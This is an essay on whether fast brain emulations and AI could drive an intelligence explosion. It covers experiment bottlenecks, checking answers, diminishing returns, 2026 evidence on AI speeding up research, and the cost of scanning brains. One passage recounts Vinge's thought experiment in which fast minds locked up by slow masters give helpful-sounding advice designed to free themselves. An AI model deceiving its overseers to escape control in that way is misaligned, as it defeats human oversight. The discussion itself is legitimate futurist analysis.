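Hanson's copied workers could transform an economy by doing ordinary jobs cheaply, but a singularity requires somebody to discover how to build better minds. Critics doubt that thinking faster would bring such discoveries much closer. A researcher who would reach a wrong conclusion after a year's thought would reach the same one in 32 seconds at Minsky's millionfold speed-up.

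Even if the emulation is faithful, cheap and very fast, a critic can object that the emulated researcher may lack the concepts or data a problem needs, or any way to notice that her answer is wrong. If she does make progress, each discovery may be so much harder than the last that her speed makes little difference. Faster thinking would help with some of these problems more than others.

### A dog's mind at high speed

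In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. At a speed-up of a million, the thousand years would take less than nine hours, but it is hard to believe that the dog would learn any algebra. Vinge called a human-level mind that runs fast "weak superhumanity". He kept "strong superhumanity" for minds that are better as well as faster, and complained that most speculation about superintelligence covered only the weak kind.

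Yudkowsky gives a human version in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Some people probably can't learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape. The tape would eventually contain correct linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't understand it.

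An emulated scientist could achieve more than a sped-up dog. Dogs have developed no science in thousands of years, while people have gone from stone tools to computer chips with much the same brains. Fast human scientists could work out whatever ordinary human scientists would over the next five centuries, if they had the same instruments. The dog is therefore a good argument against expecting a fast person to become something more than a person, which was also Chalmers's point, but it does little to show that fast people would be useless.

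Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over several years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that would also set them free. But he expected a mind this fast to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, when a single week would feel like about 19,000 years.

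Marcus Hutter, a commentator on Chalmers's paper, separated speed from intelligence more sharply in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). If engineers sped up a whole simulated society along with its simulated world, the inhabitants would notice nothing, because their clocks and seasons would speed up too. By their own calendar, their science would advance at the same rate as before. Speed gives a mind an advantage only over things that have not sped up, such as a rival or an approaching asteroid. For the same reason, anything the fast mind needs from the slow world will seem to take a very long time to arrive.

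### Waiting for the experiment

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he quotes a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's idle computers and solves protein folding within hours. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a nanotechnology device. Kelly supposes that a smarter-than-human AI appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, in February 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

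Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it, he argues, because the literature doesn't contain enough of the right data. Somebody has to run the experiments, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A mouse lives for two or three years, so five life-span experiments that each depend on the previous one would take more than a decade. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run faster than the things they represent, but researchers have to test the simulations against the real thing.

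Kelly readily concedes that a superhuman AI would speed up science. The disagreement is therefore about how much, and a simple formula gives a first answer. Suppose that researchers spend a share *f* of a project's time thinking and the rest waiting for experiments, and that their thinking then runs *s* times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *f*) years of waiting and *f*/*s* years of thinking, so research speeds up by

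1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a faster part improves a whole machine.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up of 5 | Speed-up of 1,000 | Speed-up of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

At a speed-up of 5, which may be the fastest that early human emulations could run, waiting for experiments makes only a modest difference in fields that are mostly thought, but at a speed-up of a million it takes up nearly all the research time. If experiments took a tenth of the original time, research can never go more than ten times faster, so going from a thousandfold speed-up to a millionfold one gains almost nothing.

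Fields differ enormously in *f*. Yudkowsky puts theoretical mathematics at one extreme, since almost nothing but thought limits it, and high-energy physics and astronomy at the other. Doubling the speed of every astronomer would achieve little, he argues, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. For the fields in between, his test is whether researchers leave their equipment idle overnight. Physicists would never do this with an accelerator, but most laboratories close so that their researchers can sleep, so those laboratories must be shorter of researchers' time than of instruments.

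The formula also treats the waiting time as fixed, but fast thinkers would try to reduce it. They could choose experiments more carefully or get more out of existing results. *Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly that a futures blog reposted in 2013, gives examples of people failing to use what they had. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used a microscope to discover cells until the seventeenth century. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but apparently never built one. The reply also describes a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a 42-pixel picture, so a mind with the right methods may need much less data than we would expect.

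Experiments can also go faster when enough money depends on them. During the Second World War, governments produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons within about six years. *Think Twice* guesses that innovation ran at three or four times its earlier rate. If experiments also ran four times as fast, the limit in the 90 per cent row would rise from 10 to 40. Yudkowsky argues that investors would fund faster instruments once instruments became the main cause of delay, but he admits that building them takes much longer than rewriting a program.

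Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study the obstacles to AI's effects, agree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, even if AI finds new drugs quickly, but they object to ending the discussion there. Regulators could reorganise drug testing, and simulations could replace some of it. But a trial that has to show whether people live longer will still take years, regardless of the number of researchers.

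Protein folding, the first step in Kelly's scenario, has since provided a test of Kelly's objection. In 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Yudkowsky had written in 2013 that if thought alone could solve this, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". It has not followed in the six years since AlphaFold 2. The program had also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. A much more intelligent system might have gone further with the same data, and predicting the shapes of natural proteins is easier than designing new machines out of proteins. But so far, events have been much closer to Kelly's account than to the two-day scenario he was mocking.

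Kelly was less convincing when he told readers to relax. Kelly (2017) still listed the belief that superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions that he said had no evidence behind them. But a tenfold speed-up would fit a century of medical research into a decade, which most people would call a very fast transformation, even if not an instant one.

### Many attempts and one good check

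Even in a field with no experiments, a fast mind can simply be wrong more often. Suppose a researcher has a probability *p* of getting a hard problem right at each attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the probability *p* that an attempt gives the correct answer is 1 per cent, the probability that at least one of a thousand attempts does so is 99.996 per cent. With a speed-up of 1,000, the researcher can make those attempts in the time one takes at normal speed.

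She also produces about 990 wrong answers. If she can't tell which answers are right, she is no better off, since any answer she picks still has a 1 per cent chance of being correct. The next table shows what happens when she has a check that always passes correct answers but sometimes lets a wrong one through.

| Share of wrong answers the check lets through | Right answers passed, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong answers passed | Chance that a passed answer is right |
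|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| All of them | 10 | 990 | 1% |

Thinking faster fills the table's middle columns sooner, but it doesn't change the last column. The chance that an accepted answer is right depends on *p* and on the quality of the check. The check also has to be quick. If a laboratory needs a week to test each answer, testing a thousand takes 19 years, however quickly the researcher produced them.

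The independence assumption is also generous. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, complete without help 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If every attempt had an independent 46 per cent chance, five attempts would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. If the agents instead always succeed at 46 per cent of the tasks and always fail at the rest, five attempts would do no better than one. The true success rate for five attempts is presumably between 46 and 95 per cent. Copies of one emulated person would have a similar problem, because a thousand copies of a physicist would share her training and her blind spots.

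### The case for speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole-brain emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom distinguishes this from quality superintelligence, which thinks better and not only faster, and he accepts that some problems may be solvable only by a better mind.

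Speed still helps people make fewer mistakes when they have a deadline. An engineer with one hour to diagnose a failing power station may have to act on her first guess. If she thought 1,000 times faster, she would have the equivalent of almost six weeks to think, enough to check her calculations, try a second method and look for evidence against her theory. People often know how to catch their errors but lack the time. This is the strongest answer to the objection that speed only produces errors faster, although extra time doesn't help with an error that all her methods share.

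Extra time can also help more than extra people. Many discoveries have to come one after another, so doubling the number of researchers will not produce them twice as fast, though doubling the speed at which researchers think might. Yudkowsky's example is that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a single game against more than fifty thousand people, who voted on their moves over the internet with advice from five strong players. Kasparov won after four months, though he could read the forum where his opponents discussed the game. A fast emulation could make the same long, connected effort in minutes.

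Yudkowsky himself doubts that faster hardware will be a key cause of an intelligence explosion, and expects better algorithms to matter more. He compares a fast mind to a whole civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection. It would spend much of its own time waiting, and use that time to look for quicker ways to act on the outside world. The total delay might not seem long to people outside.

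### Naam's shrinking gains

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer whose novels feature uploaded minds, thinks the difficulty of the problems will stop the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he notes that simulating molecules is still hard, even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, because the computation needed grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate approximations, doubling the size of the molecule quadruples the computation. Naam supposes that designing intelligence is at least this hard.

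An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of 41 per cent (Naam rounds it to 40). The next generation would gain 19 per cent and the one after that 9 per cent. Together, all the generations after the first AI would only double its intelligence.

Naam gives the results without the equation, but a simple model reproduces them. In this model, the original team has an intelligence of 1, a mind of intelligence *I* does *I* units of work in a fixed period, and designing a mind of intelligence *J* takes *J*²/4 units. Each mind can then design a successor of intelligence 2√*I* in that period. Starting from 1, the successors have intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on. These values approach 4 but never pass it, because a mind of intelligence 4 could only design another of intelligence 2√4, which is 4.

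In the model, every generation gets the same time and the same computers, and every generation has to start the design again from nothing. Each of the last two columns below drops one of these two assumptions.

| Generation | Naam's assumptions | Each keeps the earlier design work | Each has twice the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1st AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd AI | 2.83 | 3.46 | 4 |
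| 3rd AI | 3.36 | 5.08 | 8 |
| 4th AI | 3.67 | 6.80 | 16 |
| 5th AI | 3.83 | 8.57 | 32 |
| Limit | 4 | None | None |

If designers can build on earlier work, intelligence grows at a nearly constant amount per generation and never levels off. With twice the computers each time, it doubles every generation, even though the problem is as hard as Naam supposes. (This takes for granted that twice the computers do twice the useful work.)

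In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes the first of these assumptions a main target. Gwern points out that Naam's argument holds resources fixed, while an intelligent system would get more, as people have. Gwern also quotes an earlier version of Naam's post, in which the new AI was only 70 per cent as intelligent as its designer. That can't be right, because the designer could copy itself and get 100 per cent with almost no effort.

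A faster mind is another way to get more work done in the same time. Under Naam's square law, a million times as much work allows a design a thousand times as intelligent, so the law would not greatly hinder Minsky's fast thinkers if design needed only thought. But Naam suspects that the difficulty might grow exponentially, in which case speed would help very little. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more cities.

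Gwern replies that people rarely need the perfect answer. By 2007, programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Small improvements can also have large consequences. By the usual rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have beaten the world champion Magnus Carlsen in about 94 per cent of games and 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and even if each extra neuron added less than the one before, together they enabled humans to go to the moon.

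Approximation works well when the designer can measure how close an answer is, as with the length of a route, but nobody has a comparable measure for a new mind. Naam himself warned that an approximate method might give an AI the wrong answer while it was trying to improve itself.

Naam also argues that corporations are already superhuman intelligences working to improve themselves. Intel used tens of thousands of people and its own chips to design better chips, and progress was steady, not runaway. But Intel could not copy its engineers or make them think faster, both of which emulation would allow. Gwern therefore thinks it would be surprising if copied minds came to outnumber people and still brought no singularity "through sheer numbers". Gwern is probably right in Hanson's economic sense of "singularity", but numbers alone don't produce minds far above the human level.

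Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly reply to Naam, compares the whole question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, because both depend on a series of probabilities that nobody knows well. Naam's exponent is one of these unknowns, since nobody has measured whether designing intelligence is a square-law problem or whether it follows any single law.

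### Thorstad on diminishing returns

David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. As Riley Harris summarises it, the claim that machines will become many times more intelligent than people within years or months is extraordinary, and there isn't enough evidence for it. Thorstad thinks ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress in AI also needs several things to improve together, so the slowest can hold back the rest. Money, energy and physics also limit progress.

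He also disputes Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The comparison of Turing with an average person shows at most that a little extra ability once made a big difference. An intelligence explosion would require this to hold at every level up to superintelligence. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design a computer, so intelligence and skill at design aren't the same thing.

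Thorstad cites the chip industry as an example. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the industry's research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. It kept up the pace by employing far more researchers.

These figures weaken the case for an explosion less than they seem to. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, while 43 years of chip progress amounted to about 21 doublings, or about five for each doubling of research effort. If the researchers had been emulations running on those chips, their numbers could have grown much faster than the difficulty of their work.

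*the ai explosion might never happen* describes this as a threshold in the returns to software research. Let *r* be the number of times a system's capability doubles when the total research behind it doubles. If the system does the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when *r* is below 1. Naam's square law makes *r* one half, so the middle column of the table above grows by a nearly constant amount. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a case between these two, in which self-improvement speeds up progress by some factor, and then progress stops accelerating.

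Thorstad has a good answer to the calculation about chips, which is that the number of transistors does not measure intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. But linear gains can be larger than they look. On the chess rating scale, for example, every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

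Readers of Harris's summary offered other replies. One pointed out, much as Hanson does, that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even with strongly diminishing returns. A defender of the paper answered that it was about a technological singularity, and that economic growth was a separate question. Another reader argued that people must be nearly the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, since they have only just become able to try. A third thought that researchers can get around bottlenecks, for example by using more computing power when they run short of data.

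None of this shows that *r* stays above 1 all the way to superintelligence. Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, but Thorstad is right that people who predict one have to show that the returns are high enough, and that nobody has done so for minds far above the human level.

### Fast thinkers in 2026

Current AI systems think fast and run in many copies, so although they are not emulations, they provide the first real evidence of what speed can do. They do best where answers are easy to check. In 2026, AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls such problems the best possible case for AI agents. Mathematicians had examined the exact statement of the problem for decades, and a program called Lean can check every step of a proof. Such problems belong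 in the top row of the table of checks, where a low *p* hardly matters.

Most work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Kruer says that describing a task precisely enough for automatic checking can take more work than doing it. A typical computer-chip project, he says, has about three engineers writing specifications and testing the design for every designer. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

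METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has found a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, now bases his case on company data instead of equations. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark suggests that by September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. That task length is 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal work, about 12 minutes. He acknowledges objections to the comparison, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

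The evidence on research speed is less favourable to the critics. METR spent 11 weeks examining AI's contribution to research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative.

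The bottleneck formula implies that AI could double the pace of research only if it sped up at least half the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This counts against Thorstad, at least for the near future. OpenAI is more cautious about its own laboratory in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than either because research has many possible bottlenecks.

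### What is left of the objection

Faster thinking can give more correct answers. Where a quick and reliable check exists, a mind that is usually wrong can still solve very hard problems by trying often enough. Naam's ceiling also no longer holds once designers can keep their earlier work or get more computers. A weaker form of the objection is still true. Speed brings correct answers only about as fast as somebody can recognise them, and in much of science that means waiting for experiments or observations.

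Making an emulated brain more intelligent by trial and error requires a good test of each change. The laboratory could give each altered copy of an emulated mathematician ten years to do original work and then check the theorems. At a speed-up of 1,000, those ten years would pass in less than four days. For an emulated biologist whose work depends on living cells, the same test would take much closer to ten years, so the laboratory would learn how to improve mathematicians long before it learned how to improve biologists. It might then have minds far better than any human at proving theorems, but no quick way to find out whether they were any better at curing cancer.

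## What a human emulation would take, and how fast it would run

On chips like today's, the first human emulation would run at most about five times as fast as a living brain and cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour. Minsky, Hanson and Bostrom all discuss emulated people who think a thousand or a million times faster than living ones. No human emulation exists to measure, so the speed and cost estimates here are calculated from what a brain contains and what a chip can do. These estimates don't show whether an emulation would behave like a person, and the best evidence on that comes from much smaller animals.

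### Worms that crawl

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, simulates the roundworm *C. elegans* from the channels in its cell membranes up to its moving body. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that signals in the model run only from the neurons to the body, so the virtual worm cannot react to what it touches. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons. It models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in fine detail and drives 96 muscles, and its virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its builders lacked measured strengths for most synapses, so they used a program to adjust the strengths until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

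Even in the worm, 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two animals of the same age and sex. In a separate study, researchers switched on neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes missing from the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

Another approach is to train neural networks on recordings instead of using the map. One group did this with recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the networks would still predict only brain activity, not behaviour.

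### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) credited the virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy". He said it needed only a map of the connections between neurons, the number of synapses in each connection, a list of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a very simple neuron model called leaky integrate-and-fire. In this model, a neuron adds up its incoming signals while its charge slowly leaks away, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and then resets.

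Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account published two days later, claims much less and does not mention the 91 per cent. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to groom when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and eats. The brain is the 2024 fly model from Berkeley, and the body is a published simulation with 87 joints. Virtual taste or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the legs, and passes it to the body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the loop repeats.

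Much of what looks lifelike in the video comes from outside the brain model. Eon used only a few of the more than a thousand descending neurons in a real fly, and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The leg movements come from controllers trained to walk by imitating real flies. The simulated fly's eyes feed signals into the brain model, but Eon calls them "somewhat 'decorative'" because they hardly influence what the fly does. Eon also says that plasticity and learning are largely missing. The synapses stay as the map recorded them, so the fly doesn't learn from finding the banana.

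Eon's fly needed machine learning to walk. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* therefore overstated the difference when it contrasted the fly with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data.

In *The digital sphinx*, a criticism from the University of Washington, researchers connected the wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body and trained artificial neural networks to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked, but a worm has no legs, so its wiring can hardly contain instructions for using six of them. The skill must have come from the training.

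The paper's published reviews are favorable to its message but point out gaps. One reviewer thought the challenge to Eon was well justified, but wanted the authors to test their claim that a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's. Another pointed out that a worm's nervous system does produce rhythms, which are useful for walking. The comparison with Eon is also inexact, because Eon set its links between brain and body by hand while the Washington group trained theirs. Eon had published no paper or code at the time, so its critics had to guess at its methods. The experiment still shows that a body's convincing walk is very weak evidence about the brain model inside it.

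### Newer flies, and one rule for learning

Later in 2026, two groups used maps of both the fly's brain and its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran one of these maps without training it. Their simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, but only 18 per cent when they shuffled the connections while keeping the number that each neuron had.

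They also added a rule for learning. In living flies, the chemical dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, a region where flies learn about smells. With this rule in the model, a virtual fly learned to turn away from an odour it had previously approached. But in the unadjusted model, any odour excited about two-thirds of the neurons that should distinguish smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. To make the learning specific to an odour, the group had to reduce one class of synapses to 15 per cent of the strength inferred from the map.

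Muñoz Arias (2026) soon challenged the navigation result in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilding the experiment and finding that a hand-written rule steered the fly. The simulated nervous system contributed only one number, representing how attractive the odour was. Shuffling the network's wiring produces a bad number, so the fly gets lost, which makes it look as though the original wiring had been finding the way.

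Muñoz Arias also ran two complete maps, one from a female fly and one from a male, in simulated bodies with several kinds of artificial muscle. Both flies stuck out their mouthparts at the taste of sugar and resisted when something pushed a leg. But they tipped over with all six legs on the ground and could not stay steady in the air, so walking and flying both needed an engineered controller. With a controller in place, the simulated nervous system could direct when the fly moved and which way it turned.

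A wiring map and a very crude neuron model produced a respectable amount of behaviour, which is encouraging for Sandberg and Bostrom's hope that builders can leave out most of the detail. But the model lacked coordination that every healthy fly has, and the one rule for learning came from many years of experiments on living flies. Researchers have no comparable set of rules for a human brain.

### How much detail, and how much computing

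Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap listed levels of detail at which someone might simulate a brain and estimated the computing power each would take. The last column below converts their estimates into H100s, the Nvidia chip that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2022. An H100 does about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of work.

| What the model follows | Operations a second | H100s to run at real time |
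|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 15,000 |
| Electrical activity in the parts of each neuron | 10^22 | 150 million |
| The chemistry inside those parts as well | 10^25 | 150 billion |
| Where the protein complexes in each cell are | 10^30 | 15 million billion |

The experts at the 2007 workshop put the necessary level somewhere from the second row to the fourth, so the computing power required is uncertain by a factor of ten million. A believer in emulation could reasonably pick the second row, and a sceptic the fourth.

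Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain". They estimate the requirements for two kinds of model without claiming that either is enough. The less demanding one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with their own electrical activity, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after use. Neither includes the long-term changes that store memories, the chemicals that alter activity across whole brain regions, or the brain's non-neuronal cells. Some researchers think a faithful model needs hundreds of compartments per neuron, which would proportionally increase the computation needed to simulate the neurons.

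The tools for brain emulation have improved far more than our knowledge of what a human emulation would take. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about 16,500 dollars for the first worm map to about 100 dollars for recent work on young zebrafish. The supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second in 2024, enough in principle for the second row of the table. The report's authors now see memory and the links between chips as a bigger obstacle than calculation speed. Over the past two decades or so, chips' peak speed has tripled every two years, while the rate at which they can fetch data from memory has grown only 1.6-fold every two years.

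### Scanning a human brain

The largest pieces of mammalian brain mapped at the level of synapses are about a cubic millimetre each, one from a mouse and one from a human. The human piece contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times as large as that piece.

To follow every connection, a scanner has to resolve details about 15 nanometres across, which are far too small for ordinary light microscopes. Electron microscopes can resolve them in very thin slices. Scanning a mouse brain with the fastest of these would take 80 machine-years, or four years with 20 machines. Scanning a human brain, which is 2,400 times as large, would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost around 100 billion dollars.

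Expansion microscopy may be much cheaper than electron microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells to between 16 and 24 times its original width, which makes synapses large enough to see with a light microscope. One laboratory used this method to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a human brain would take about 900,000 machine-years, which is longer than with electron microscopy. Other light microscopes work 56 times as fast, but at a coarser resolution. If engineers could reach that speed at the finer resolution, the job would take 16,000 machine-years. To finish in a year would take 16,000 microscopes, which would cost 4 billion dollars at 250,000 dollars each. That figure is a target, because no microscope yet combines the speed and resolution it assumes.

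Light microscopy can also show more of a synapse's chemistry. Antibodies with fluorescent labels can show which receptors a synapse contains, whereas an electron microscope shows its shape but very little of its chemistry. This could matter a great deal because scanning destroys the brain, and the builders cannot go back if they later discover that they needed a protein they had not labelled. So they would want to scan and test several mice before risking a person.

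The images would fill between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes, while the world's total digital storage is about 16. Compression can already shrink such data 128-fold without spoiling the reconstruction, so storage looks manageable. Tracing the neurons is harder. In the human sample, experts spent about 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the computer's mistakes. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 150 million working years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an AI system that reportedly checks neurons 84 times as fast. Even if it did as well on human tissue, nearly two million working years would remain, so AI will have to do almost all of the checking by itself. That is a reasonable hope, given how fast AI has been improving.

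### The missing rules

Even a perfect scan would not show the rules for how synapses change. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, an essay by a researcher who tries to work out what each part of the brain is for, argues that people who want to copy a brain without understanding it greatly underestimate how hard these rules are to find.

In one of the examples, breastfeeding, certain neurons in the baby's mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes while the baby suckles. Each time, they release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions connect these neurons. Researchers knew what behaviour they wanted to explain and could reach the cells fairly easily, yet they spent about twenty years on a model that produced the pulses from the properties of single neurons. The cells turned out to also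 release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

Another example is that people come to dislike a food that made them ill, even if the nausea came hours after the meal. One study found molecular switches in neurons that respond to new tastes. These switches turn on within half an hour and stay on for three to eight hours, presumably so that a later signal of nausea can act on them. An experimenter who assumes that a neuron's behavior depends only on what happened in the past few seconds would find such data baffling.

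The essay concludes that builders will have to understand what the brain's parts do, which Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped to avoid. The virtual flies are some evidence against this, since a few simple rules gave them a useful set of reflexes. But reflexes last a fraction of a second, while the essay's hardest examples unfold over minutes and hours, as does human research.

If the essay is right, there is less reason for Chalmers's doubt that copying a brain leads to greater intelligence, because people who had worked out how the brain learns would also know a good deal about improving it. The essay gives the example of a brain with ten times as many neurons in its cortex. So emulation may be either relatively quick to achieve but hard to improve, or very slow to achieve but fairly easy to improve. The second kind would be a better start for an intelligence explosion, but the same knowledge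 would let people build a brain-like AI without scanning anybody, which the essay predicts would happen within a couple of years of the first upload.

Laboratories could also search for the rules by brute force, growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them in a controlled way, killing them at a chosen moment and recording the state of their molecules. Each measurement might cost 30 to 100 dollars. A million measurements would cost about 100 million dollars, far less than the scan, but a hundred million would cost 5 to 10 billion, more than the scan. Nobody knows which number is closer to what is needed, because no one has yet worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron.

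Small errors in these rules might leave an emulation recognisable as the original person but behaving as if permanently drunk.

### When it might happen

Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, roughly estimates that if researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly, a convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s. The first human emulation would follow by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars.

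He says costs could easily be ten times higher than he estimates, and that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. At the upper end, the project would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and finish close to 2100. He doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as people who follow AI might expect, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many require people with years of practice to work on real tissue. If he means the kind of model whose cost the 2025 report estimates, even this emulation would be unable to form lasting memories.

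No good survey asks experts when human emulation will arrive. The closest is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people about computer systems with conscious experience of any kind. The median answers gave a 20 per cent chance of such a system by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. A conscious emulation would count, so someone who gives these answers cannot consistently put the chance of one by 2050 above 50 per cent. Participants thought brain simulations were the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience, but they expected machine learning to produce the first conscious system. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

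Eighty-nine per cent of the participants thought digital minds were unlikely to come before AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, reports that AGI forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047, and some heads of leading AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Schons's human emulation has a fair chance of arriving before AGI only if the slowest of these forecasts is right.

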